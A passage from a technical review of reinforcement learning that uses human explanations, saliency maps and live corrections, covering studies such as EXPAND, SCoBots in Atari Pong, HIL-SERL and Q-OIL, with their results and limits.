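Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help either. The agent learned less when it was given the explanation it had to generate than when it had to generate the explanation unaided, presumably because it could copy the words without working them out from the image.

The main comparisons had three to five training runs per condition. In the four tasks in the table, the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.2 percentage points, so gaps of 29 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. Some control experiments had only two runs. The result may also depend on the task. Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier pilot study by Tulli and others that found no benefit from explanations in a simple symbolic environment. They suggest that those explanations may not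 have referred to the task's structure.

The agents started with no knowledge of language and learned from many repetitions of sentences built from a few templates. A person could hardly describe every object an agent passes during training. The experiment therefore does not show what an agent could learn from a few remarks.

### Choosing between rules that earn the same reward

Lampinen and colleagues also built a task with the same problem as a bin that always stands in the same corner. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

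Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Agents that had learned to generate explanations mentioning only one feature chose the object that was unique in that feature 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture. The rewards were identical in all conditions, so only the explanations can account for the difference.

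This is strong evidence that an explanation can determine which feature an agent learns when the reward does not. It also means the agent depends on whoever chooses the explanation. Nothing in the task made shape more correct than texture, and agents followed whichever feature the program named. A teacher who consistently named the wrong feature would probably have steered them just as well.

### Learning to experiment

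The task with the wand comes closer to testing understanding, because the agent has to find out for itself which feature matters. Each episode has four trials, and the reward depends on the same hidden feature (colour, shape or texture) throughout. In the first three trials, no object is unique, but the agent has a "magic wand" that can change one feature of one object per trial. In the fourth trial, the wand does not work, and a different object is unique in each feature. A correct choice earns 10 in the fourth trial and 1 in the earlier trials.

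At the easy level, all the objects start out the same. The agent can change the colour of one object and pick it up. If it earns a reward, colour is the hidden feature, and if not, the agent can try shape next. At the hard level, the objects come in pairs, such as two red and two blue. Changing a red object to blue leaves one red object, which the agent has to pick up instead of the one it changed.

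Agents trained with explanations succeeded in more than 90% of the tests at both levels, and the others did no better than chance. The explanations named the hidden feature after each choice, but the agent only had to predict them and never received them as input, so it had to infer the feature from the results of its own experiments. Explanations of the reward were essential here, because agents that learned only to describe objects made no progress at the hard level.

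These agents understood something about the task, if understanding means using the task's real structure in new cases. They had learned a procedure for finding the relevant feature, and it worked when the answer changed between episodes. The experiment did not test whether they could apply the procedure outside rooms of this type.

### Marking the relevant objects

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma et al., 2021) introduces EXPAND, a method that uses feedback a person could more easily provide. A trainer watches a recording of a recent run, labels actions "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. The agent also learns from the task reward by Q-learning.

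The labels enter training through an *advantage loss*, a penalty for ranking the actions differently from the trainer. Suppose the cleaning robot wrongly estimates the Q-values of laying a rug and vacuuming at 0.90 and 0.73. If the trainer labels vacuuming "good", it should be the best action, so the loss is the gap between the two values, 0.17. If the trainer labels laying the rug "bad", its value should be lower than that of the best alternative by a margin of 0.05, so the loss is 0.90 − (0.73 − 0.05) = 0.22. Training adjusts the estimates to reduce the loss, which reaches zero once the ranking agrees with the label. EXPAND thus treats a label as a judgement of whether an action is right, as policy shaping does, whereas COACH treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.

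The boxes enter training through blurring. For each labelled image x, EXPAND makes five copies with different amounts of blur everywhere outside the boxes. If M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and G(x) is the fully blurred image, each copy is

x · M + G(x) · (1 − M).

The paper's printed formula swaps M and 1 − M, which would blur the relevant objects, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.

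EXPAND uses the copies in two ways. It applies the trainer's label to each of them, since vacuuming is still right when the wallpaper is blurred. It also adds an *invariance loss*, which penalizes the agent for changing its Q-values when only irrelevant parts of the image have changed:

L = average over copies and actions of |Q(original image, action) − Q(blurred copy, action)|.

If blurring changes the robot's estimates from 0.90 and 0.73 to 0.80 and 0.75, the differences are 0.10 and 0.02, and the invariance loss is their average, 0.06. EXPAND multiplies this loss by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage loss. Each use of the blurred copies worked better than labels alone, and combining these uses worked best.

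Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on four Atari games and a small taxi game in which the agent has to deliver the right passenger. In the main experiments, agents that had already learned the games supplied the labels, and hand-written programs drew the boxes. Over five runs per method, EXPAND reached near-optimal play in the taxi game and Pong with 35% less experience. In the driving game Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 points after 80,000 steps, while a deep-learning version of TAMER needed 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, EXPAND did about as well as labels alone.

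The paper's figure of over 30% fewer "human signals" comes from these runs. The scripted teacher gave feedback at fixed intervals, so an agent that needed a third fewer steps also needed about a third less feedback. The researchers did not measure this saving with human trainers.

Three graduate students trained agents in Enduro, the only game with human trainers. Each method had three runs of at most 30 minutes. The students averaged 2,405 labels per run when they gave only labels and 2,026, or 16% fewer, when they also marked objects. Marking was quick because software had already found the cars and lanes, so the students mainly had to deselect what was irrelevant. The software also applied each response to all frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. EXPAND clearly outperformed learning from labels alone. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game and three trainers,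 and the researchers did not measure how accurate the boxes were.

Other ways of using the same boxes worked badly. One method penalized the agent when a saliency map computed from its network differed from the trainer's boxes, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Another method trained a separate network to predict the boxes in new images and used its predictions to filter the agent's input. This helped in Pong but hurt performance in the visually more complex games. How an explanation is used in training therefore matters at least as much as whether the agent gets one.

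EXPAND's tests measured how quickly agents learned, not how well they performed under changed conditions. In Pong, the program marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, so the blurring never affected the opponent's paddle. An agent that relied on that paddle instead of the ball would have satisfied the invariance loss perfectly.

### Removing the opponent from Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents do watch the opponent's paddle. They used agents called SCoBots, which decide in steps that a person can read. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour, then calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these named concepts,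 and the researchers convert the result into a decision tree. In Skiing, for example, one branch steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In nine Atari games, SCoBots played about as well as ordinary deep networks or better, but they took nearly error-free object lists from the game's memory instead of having to recognize objects on the screen.

In Pong, the tree's decisions depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions had a 99.6% correlation over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

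The researchers then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. They also trained a SCoBot whose object list excluded the opponent, to simulate a human expert's intervention. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21, and random play scores −20.7.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
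| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The differences in ordinary Pong are well within the variation between the three training runs, so the normal score does not show the shortcut or its repair. Hiding the opponent could make a deep network fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. This explanation is less plausible for the SCoBot, because an object that the tree does not use cannot affect its decisions. The version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stands still also helps to rule out this explanation.

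The repaired agent can no longer aim away from the opponent, but it can win with steep shots that are hard to reach. With a less drastic remedy, a bonus for keeping its paddle level with the ball, an agent also learned to play without relying on the opponent.

Named concepts also make it easier to correct a flawed reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys at the bottom earns more points. Deep networks and unguided SCoBots scored points without completing the level. SCoBots given an extra reward for moving towards the joey completed it every time.

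In Pong, the researchers knew which concept to remove only after the agent's explanation, the tree, showed them what was wrong. Their success shows that a person can repair a known shortcut in this way, but they had designed the agent themselves. The study did not test whether other people could read the tree and find the fault.

### Saliency from people and from other models

Drawing boxes on thousands of images is tedious, so later work tries to make do with fewer markings. In Liang, Thomason and Bıyık's *ViSaRL* (2024), a person clicks on the relevant parts of a few images, and a neural network learns to predict such markings, called saliency maps, for all the others. A second network learns to represent images together with their saliency maps, and the agent learns from these representations.

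In four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, the average success rate was 48% without saliency maps, 57% when the researchers used the maps only to prepare the representation, and 65% when the agent also received a predicted map with every image. Each figure comes from three training runs. Receiving an explanation as input helped here but not in the odd-one-out tasks, possibly because the map contains only a location, so the agent cannot copy an answer from it.

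Liang and colleagues also tested the agents with new colours and moving videos in the background. With new colours, their method scored on average 19% higher than rival methods, and with videos it scored 35% higher. The comparison did not include their own agent without saliency, so we cannot tell how much of this robustness came from the maps.

With a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts at picking up and moving objects, compared with 14 of 40 without saliency. In this experiment, the robot learned by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, and a person had marked only ten images per task.

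General-purpose saliency models could not replace the person. One trained on ordinary photographs picked out the robot arm, the most conspicuous thing in the image, but missed the drawer handle, which mattered for the task.

A model that can interpret the task may do better. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces all human marking with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model takes sampled frames from a demonstration, summarizes the task and lists the objects that may appear. Another program tracks these objects, and the model selects those that could explain the expert's action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. Training then penalizes the learner's network for responding to anything outside the selected regions.

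In a driving simulator, the researchers added icons at the edge of the image to show what the driver had done a moment earlier. Drivers often continue what they were doing, so a model can often match the demonstrations by copying the icons without looking at the road. This is a good test for shortcuts, but the experiment used imitation learning, so it does not establish that the method would work with rewards.

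| Routes and images | Driving score with machine-made maps |
|---|---|
| Familiar routes, normal images | 62.4 |
| Familiar routes, with icons | 44.7 |
| New routes, normal images | 30.2 |
| New routes, with icons | 26.8 |

Plain imitation scored 47.8 on familiar routes and 12.2 on new ones, even without the icons. The icons still hurt the performance of the agent with saliency maps, so the maps reduced its reliance on the shortcut but didn't eliminate it. On normal images, the saliency-map method scored about two points higher than the best method based on recordings of where human drivers looked. That lead is smaller than the standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that the machine-made maps were about as useful as human gaze.

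Gong and colleagues tested a real robot arm with ten attempts per condition. With irrelevant objects in the background, the arm trained by plain imitation lifted a carrot once and failed every attempt to pull a pot. With saliency maps, it lifted the carrot seven times and pulled the pot six times.

### Small changes still defeat game-playing agents

Agents also learn shortcuts in games other than Pong. Blüml and colleagues tested agents from several learning algorithms on 15 Atari games, each with one small change that should make the game easier or leave it about as hard. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a motorway, and in the modified version all the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the ice blocks that the player jumps on stop moving.

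About 130 people practised the original version of a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and the modified version. They scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning algorithms, lost more than half of its score in ten of the games, and the other algorithms lost more.

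SCoBots had the smallest losses, about 20% overall across a wider set of changes. Like other agents that work from lists of objects, they were unaffected by new colours, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. Giving an agent a list of objects therefore does not guarantee that it learns how those objects matter in the game.

The problem persists in newer work. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a large set of Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They trained agents with a standard algorithm on 15 unmodified games, three times each, and tested them on modified versions, where the agents mostly did worse and rarely improved. Some of the modifications change the gameplay substantially, so a drop in performance is weaker evidence of a shortcut here than in games that people found easier.

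Even agents that learn to predict a game can play it well without predicting it accurately. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines five agents that practise inside a "world model", a network that predicts what will happen next. The researchers froze these models, tested them separately from the agents, and found them much weaker than the agents' play suggested. The gap was common across 26 games. Training the models to reconstruct important regions more accurately, such as the ball and paddles in Pong, made four of them more useful for learning the game. This is similar to a saliency map, but applied to the agent's predictions instead of its actions.

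Agents' attention also shifts as they learn. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents playing custom versions of Pong focused first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on their own. An explanation of what matters might therefore help most early in training, but the experiment did not include explanations.

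None of the agents in these large comparisons had help of this kind except SCoBots, which start from concepts that people chose. The comparisons therefore show how common the problem is, but not how well explanations solve it. The most direct evidence that explanations can solve it comes from the odd-one-out test, the hidden opponent in Pong and the driving icons. In all three, the researchers knew which misleading feature to test for, and an agent that has unlearned one shortcut may still have others.

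### Wrong and incomplete explanations

Neither Lampinen's group nor Guan's varied how often the explanations were wrong, and the SCoBots experiments did not include an expert who removed the wrong concept on purpose. With 5% of object detections failing and positions randomly shifted by a few pixels, a neural-network version of the SCoBots agent learned about as well as it did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. However, random noise in what the agent perceives is a milder problem than a mistaken belief about what matters.

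The odd-one-out experiments partly show how a teacher's mistaken beliefs might affect an agent. Agents given randomly chosen explanations did no better or worse than agents given none. When the explanations consistently named one feature, the agents used that feature. If the same holds for human teachers, occasional slips would mostly waste the teacher's effort, but the agent would learn to act on a consistent misconception.

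Removing information from an agent's input can also lower its performance. In the game Boxing, the guided SCoBot scored 69 and the unguided one 97. The researchers had removed the concepts they considered unimportant, including past positions and speeds. They did not test which removal caused the drop, but an agent that cannot see how its opponent is moving is plausibly at a disadvantage. In *ViSaRL*'s simulated tasks, blacking out everything the saliency map did not mark reduced a simpler network's success rate from 46% to 36%. Giving the same network both the full image and the map raised the rate to 58%.

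Gaps in a saliency map can remove most of its benefit. *AutoFocus-IL* normally keeps recently detected objects on the map for a few frames in case the detector misses them. Without this memory, the driving score on familiar routes fell from 62.4 to 49.8, barely above plain imitation. The benefit levelled off once about 75% of the frames had maps, so marking every frame was less important. The vision-language model reassesses which objects matter only when the set of visible objects changes, so it can miss a pedestrian who was already in view and steps onto a crossing.

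Guidance can be sensible but incomplete. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags as fast as possible. In the SCoBots experiments, an agent rewarded for its position relative to the next two flags learned to stop between them. With an added reward for speed, the average score improved to −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human player.

An omission does less damage when the agent can overrule the explanation. A SCoBot cannot use a concept that an expert has removed from its list. The repair in Pong required this guarantee, but if the expert removes a concept by mistake, further experience will not bring it back. With EXPAND, if a trainer forgets to mark a car in Enduro, the invariance loss pushes the agent to ignore that car, but the task reward still pushes it to notice cars whenever it hits one. An agent that only has to predict explanations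 has the most freedom, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this makes their method safer in domains too complex for simple explanations. However, this freedom also means that a correct explanation does not guarantee the removal of a shortcut.

A human teacher would also struggle to know which explanation the agent needs. Most people asked to mark the relevant objects in Pong would probably include both paddles, as EXPAND's program did. That is correct for a human player, because the opponent's position shows where to aim. It is wrong only for an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, and a person who sees only the agent's winning scores cannot tell that it does this.

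## Robot trials: people correcting an agent while it learns

In robot trials, a person watches a robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. Unlike the scripted teachers in most simulations, the person may hesitate or fumble with the controls. Their corrections may come late, take a roundabout route or follow a different plan from the robot's. The systems described here differ mainly in how closely the robot follows these corrections.

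### How a takeover enters learning

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, the system that the later ones build on or compete with. One of its tasks is to push a memory card into a computer's motherboard. Training goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot arm for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier learns from them to recognize a seated card in the camera images. It then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 for anything else.
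2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 times. These steps go into a demonstration memory.
3. The robot practises on its own, choosing a movement ten times a second. Each step goes into a general memory, which records the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in every direction. The robot carries out the operator's action instead of its own. Corrected steps go into both memories, but the robot's own steps go only into the general one.
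5. Meanwhile, a second program draws training examples from the memories, half from each, updates the Q-values and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Drawing half of the examples from each memory gives corrections extra weight. If the demonstration memory holds 3,000 steps and the general memory 30,000, training uses a corrected step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

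The update is close to ordinary Q-learning, with an extra step that shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. It does not train the robot to copy the operator. A correction helps because it leads to a reward that the robot might never have found by chance, and the robot can still find a better route later. On the card task, HIL-SERL finished in 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for a robot that learned by imitation. With the task's discount factor of 0.97 per step, finishing in the shorter time is worth nearly three times as much.

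The imitating robot used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. In most tasks it had as many practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections, but it learned by copying the corrections. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task in the table.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time (hours) | Success by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% |
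| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 | 26% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 | 77% |
| Fit its second side panel | 1.75 | 79% |
| Fit its top panel | 1 | 35% |
| Fit part of a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 | 79% |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% |
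| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% |

A policy that succeeds in a hundred trials in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The trials also test only one trained policy, so they don't show how often training would produce one as reliable.

Live corrections were essential for only some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. The robot learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations alone, as live corrections would have been impractical with a fast-moving whip. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it touches.

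Luo and colleagues also advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable. The robot probably learns to rate a bad position highly because the operator succeeded from there, even though the robot could not yet have done so.

### When people step in, and how good their corrections are

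In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned by HIL-SERL's method. Each person supervised three tasks, giving 24 runs and about 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were corrections. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to score every action by the robot or the person.

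People took over when the robot's progress had stalled, rather than in response to single bad actions. The estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover, but its action just before the takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times.

In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress rule were real takeovers (11.4% for the other rule). Stalled progress was the best explanation tested, but it leaves much about when people took over unexplained.

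The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. After a corrective action, the remaining route to the goal was on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations, so people steered worse when they had to start from wherever the robot had got stuck. About 30% of the corrected stretches left the robot further from the goal than before.

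These scores may be too harsh. A person may want to grasp an object from the left when the expert policy grasps it from the right, so the first step of a sensible plan can be scored as a mistake. The participants also watched the robot through two camera views on a screen and could not rotate its gripper. Someone standing next to a real robot might do better.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with four human supervisors, then repeated the comparison with scripted teachers. A teacher that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the people. Teachers that stepped in at random or after bad actions produced different rankings, and the latter favoured imitation. Researchers who use a scripted teacher can therefore choose the wrong method just because the teacher intervenes at the wrong moments.

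### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

If corrections are only somewhat better than the robot's own actions, the robot should try them but not copy them permanently. Teegavarapu and colleagues' proposed method, Q-OIL, therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for each corrected step, but this bonus has a dangerous side effect.

The robot is carrying its last load and is one cell from the bin. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right step is worth 0.90 and a step in the wrong direction 0.73. If a person moves the robot back whenever it takes the wrong step, and this corrected step earns a bonus of 0.3, the corrected step is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.11. Since the wrong step leads to the correction, its value rises to 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1.00. That is more than the right step's 0.90, so the robot learns to take the wrong step to get the correction. If the person corrects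 it every time, the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly, and the wrong step's estimated value climbs to 1.42.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates:

- The *task estimate* ignores bonuses. It puts the corrected step at 0.81 and the wrong step at 0.73.
- The *optimistic estimate* includes the bonus for the step itself but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task estimate. The corrected step is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.11, but the wrong step is still worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

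The policy follows the optimistic estimate. If the robot is two cells away, it will try what the person did, but it has no reason to seek out that position. The bonus also fades, because the robot gets nothing extra when it takes the same step unaided, and such steps gradually outnumber the corrected ones in its memory. Q-OIL also imitates corrections, but only weakly.

In simulated tasks, success hardly changed as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but when they used a single set of estimates, success fell as the bonus grew.

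On a real robot arm, Q-OIL learned to drop a pen into a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than competing methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts. Most runs trained for at most 10,000 steps, whereas HIL-SERL's memory-card task took 32,000, so the comparison mainly shows that Q-OIL learns faster.

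The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They compared Q-OIL with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections.

| Two-armed task | Q-OIL | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket: success | 50% of 30 attempts | 0% of 30 attempts |
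| Same task: training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube: success | 7 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Same task: training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result could easily be due to chance, but the backpack result is unlikely to be, at least for those two trained policies. Q-OIL should help more when the supervisor's corrections are worse. In simulation, its lead was largest with the worst corrections, and imitation was competitive when the corrections were perfect.

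### Letting a program take over

Watching a robot for hours is tedious, so Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tried to automate the supervisor in *UniIntervene*. They trained a network to estimate how close the robot is to success. The system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, and takes over if the shortfall persists. People in the Q-OIL study relied on much the same cue. After taking over, the system searches a memory of past rescues for a similar situation and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it.

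The memory stores only corrections that reached a state with a high estimated value, which screens out failed ones. But the system imitates the recorded movements, so it can still learn a clumsy route to a good state.

Across five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a fall of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, or seven percentage points; the paper's figure of 8.6% is the relative improvement. With 20 test attempts per task, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The reduction in human effort is much larger, but the operator's expectations could have affected it, because the operator decides when to step in.

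*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, adds a scheduler that learns when to give control to the robot's policy, to a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, or to a hand-structured program that plans movements from the positions of objects. The scheduler also regularly makes the robot work unaided for a while, because otherwise it might keep choosing the two reliable alternatives and miss improvements in the policy.

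| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In this comparison, UniIntervene no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, but it still required less human effort. The successor almost eliminated human control, yet the robot still had help in 56% of its training steps. Most of that help depended on knowledge that engineers had supplied in advance. When the researchers removed the planning program, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tested this. The method thus avoids imperfect human corrections largely by replacing them with a program that someone must be able to write.

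### Hesitant, coarse and inconsistent corrections

Taking over is much harder with a humanoid robot than with a single arm. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment first matches the robot's pose, then controls its body and both hands. Even skilled operators start by hesitating or pulling a hand back. *ROVE* labels this "adaptation stage" separately from the recovery that follows.

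ROVE subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 for an unaided failure. It also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, so that neither the robot's mistake nor the operator's hesitation gets credit for the rescue. Q-OIL's two sets of estimates address the same problem.

ROVE's value estimates are also deliberately optimistic. Suppose the robot has been in the same situation twice, and lost 100 points over the rest of the task once and 300 points the other time. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −200. If good outcomes count nine times as much as bad ones, the estimate is −120, which is closer to what a competent recovery achieves. Training then labels the 30% of actions with the highest estimated advantage as good and steers the policy towards them.

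The robot trained between rounds of data collection, not during them. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard (20 test attempts) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 test attempts). The clearest sign in these trials that careless use of human help can do harm came when the robot imitated all of the corrections. It performed worse than it had before any corrections and often hesitated as the operators had.

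The evidence for the exact placement of the penalty is weaker. Applying it at the start of the takeover reduced success at the whiteboard from 80% to 50%, but the researchers had also changed how far ahead the value estimates extended, and that change alone reduced success to 65%. The remaining drop to 50% is a difference of three trials out of 20.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a preference comparison. The operator's action is the preferred one, and the action that the robot was about to take is the rejected one. Training pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a weight that depends on their current Q-values:

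weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q of the operator's action − Q of the robot's current action))).

If the operator's action has a Q-value of 0.9 and the robot's current action 0.3, the weight is 0.65. It falls to 0.50 when the two values are equal, and to 0.35 when the robot's action is better by 0.6. A correction therefore has less influence once the robot's own action is better, but it still has some. Another part of the training pushes the weight towards zero in situations where nobody intervened.

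Mo and colleagues tested how precise the corrections need to be. Normally the operator moved the robot close to the desired path. In the test, the operator only moved it out of danger, without bringing it closer to finishing the task. When the task was moving a sandbag, the success rate fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, a rival method that relies more on imitation. So people who can see that something is about to go wrong might still be useful teachers, even if they cannot do the task well.

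*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections to constrain the robot's value estimates. It learns a reference policy from demonstrations and from takeovers that ended in success. It then penalizes value estimates for the reference policy's action that fall below what this experience suggests, but not those that exceed it. It also lowers the estimates for up to ten of the robot's steps before a takeover, which fits the finding that people respond to a stretch of poor progress.

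ReF-HIL then puts a "fence" around the actions that people tend to take in each situation. Training pulls the robot back towards the reference action only when it goes outside the fence, so within it the robot can look for better actions without any penalty for differing from the human. On five tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes of training, and its final policies succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts.

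After about 70 minutes, success at routing a two-branched cable was 45% with a penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence, and 90% without the penalty. That comparison had one training run per version, but it agrees with ROVE's finding that too much imitation limits a robot's improvement. The fence itself can also limit improvement. In a task that involved meshing gears, removing it raised success from 95% to 100%, and the robot finished in about half the time. Luo, Wang and their co-authors suggest that in tasks that need only local adjustments, a fence may do little to help exploration while still restricting improvement, particularly when the corrections are inconsistent.

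### One method, very different results

Several of these papers use HIL-SERL as a baseline, and its success rate varies enormously between them.

| Paper | Success of HIL-SERL | Success of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% on every task | – |
| UniIntervene | 81% on average | 88% on average |
| UniIntervene++ | 83.67% on average | 89.67% on average |
| OHP-RL | 16% to 98%, depending on the task | 68% to 100% |
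| ReF-HIL | 0% to 16.7%, depending on the task | 91.7% to 100% |

The tasks, robots and training times differ, so these figures don't contradict each other, but it also means that success rates from different papers can't meaningfully rank the new systems. Even within the same research group, HIL-SERL's success rate at inserting a tube was 60% in the first UniIntervene paper and 85% in the second, a bigger change than most of the improvements the two papers report. In each comparison, the researchers who designed the winning method also set up its rivals, and they presumably knew best how to tune their own. Tests of all these systems on the same tasks by an independent laboratory would provide much better evidence.

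### Recovering from mistakes and coping with change

Live corrections are a good way to teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes, because they start from states the robot has reached. DAgger also trains on such states, which is why its errors grow more slowly with task length than those of plain imitation. With reinforcement learning, the robot can then practise the recovery and find its own version of it.

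HIL-SERL's robots recovered when the researchers interfered with them. One picked the object up again after somebody forced its gripper open, and another inserted the memory card while the motherboard was moving. Luo, Xu and their co-authors credit much of this to the robot's own exploration. They show these tests as video examples and give no success rate for them.

*UniIntervene++* describes a similar case, in which a robot closed its gripper without catching a ring. One rival system steered the robot back to the demonstrated path, so it moved to the target without the ring. The paper's own system opened the gripper, realigned it and tried again. This is a single example, and the retry came from the hand-structured assistance during training, so it does not show that the robot had learned to recover by itself.

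These trials provide much less evidence about robustness to changed conditions. Their success rates come from the tasks the robots had practised, usually with starting positions that varied by a few centimetres or within some other fixed range. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind, including HIL-SERL, do not explicitly consider visual robustness, such as whether the robot still works when the scene looks different.

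There is also reason to doubt that ordinary corrections would provide it, because people step in when the robot is visibly failing. If a robot finds the socket by its position relative to a lamp that never moves, it succeeds throughout training, so nobody corrects the shortcut.

The supervisors were also a narrow group. The eight people in the Q-OIL study already knew how to steer robots, and ROVE used trained motion-capture operators. All the tasks took place in controlled settings. A newcomer at home would probably give worse corrections, and might not know which situations the robot still needs to practise unless it could indicate where it is uncertain.

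## Teaching experiments: does an agent that explains itself get better feedback?

A teacher who knows what a learner has misunderstood can work on that point instead of repeating what the learner already knows. If this holds for artificial learners, an agent that shows what it hasn't learned should get more useful feedback for the same human effort. Teaching experiments test this by giving only some teachers information about the agent.

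Teachers probably need help judging what a robot has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), simulated teachers that received no signals from the robot greatly overestimated how well it was doing. Real people can even see learning where there is none. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them the robot learned nothing, but its scripted gaze and movements still led people to exaggerate their demonstrations and adjust their timing.

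### Asking about the neglected feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* tests the idea most directly. Its robot learns from demonstrations to carry a coffee cup past a laptop, and has to find out which features the demonstrators neglected. The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, measures how much each feature, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop, varies between demonstrations. If the cup is nearly upright every time, the person was probably controlling its tilt.

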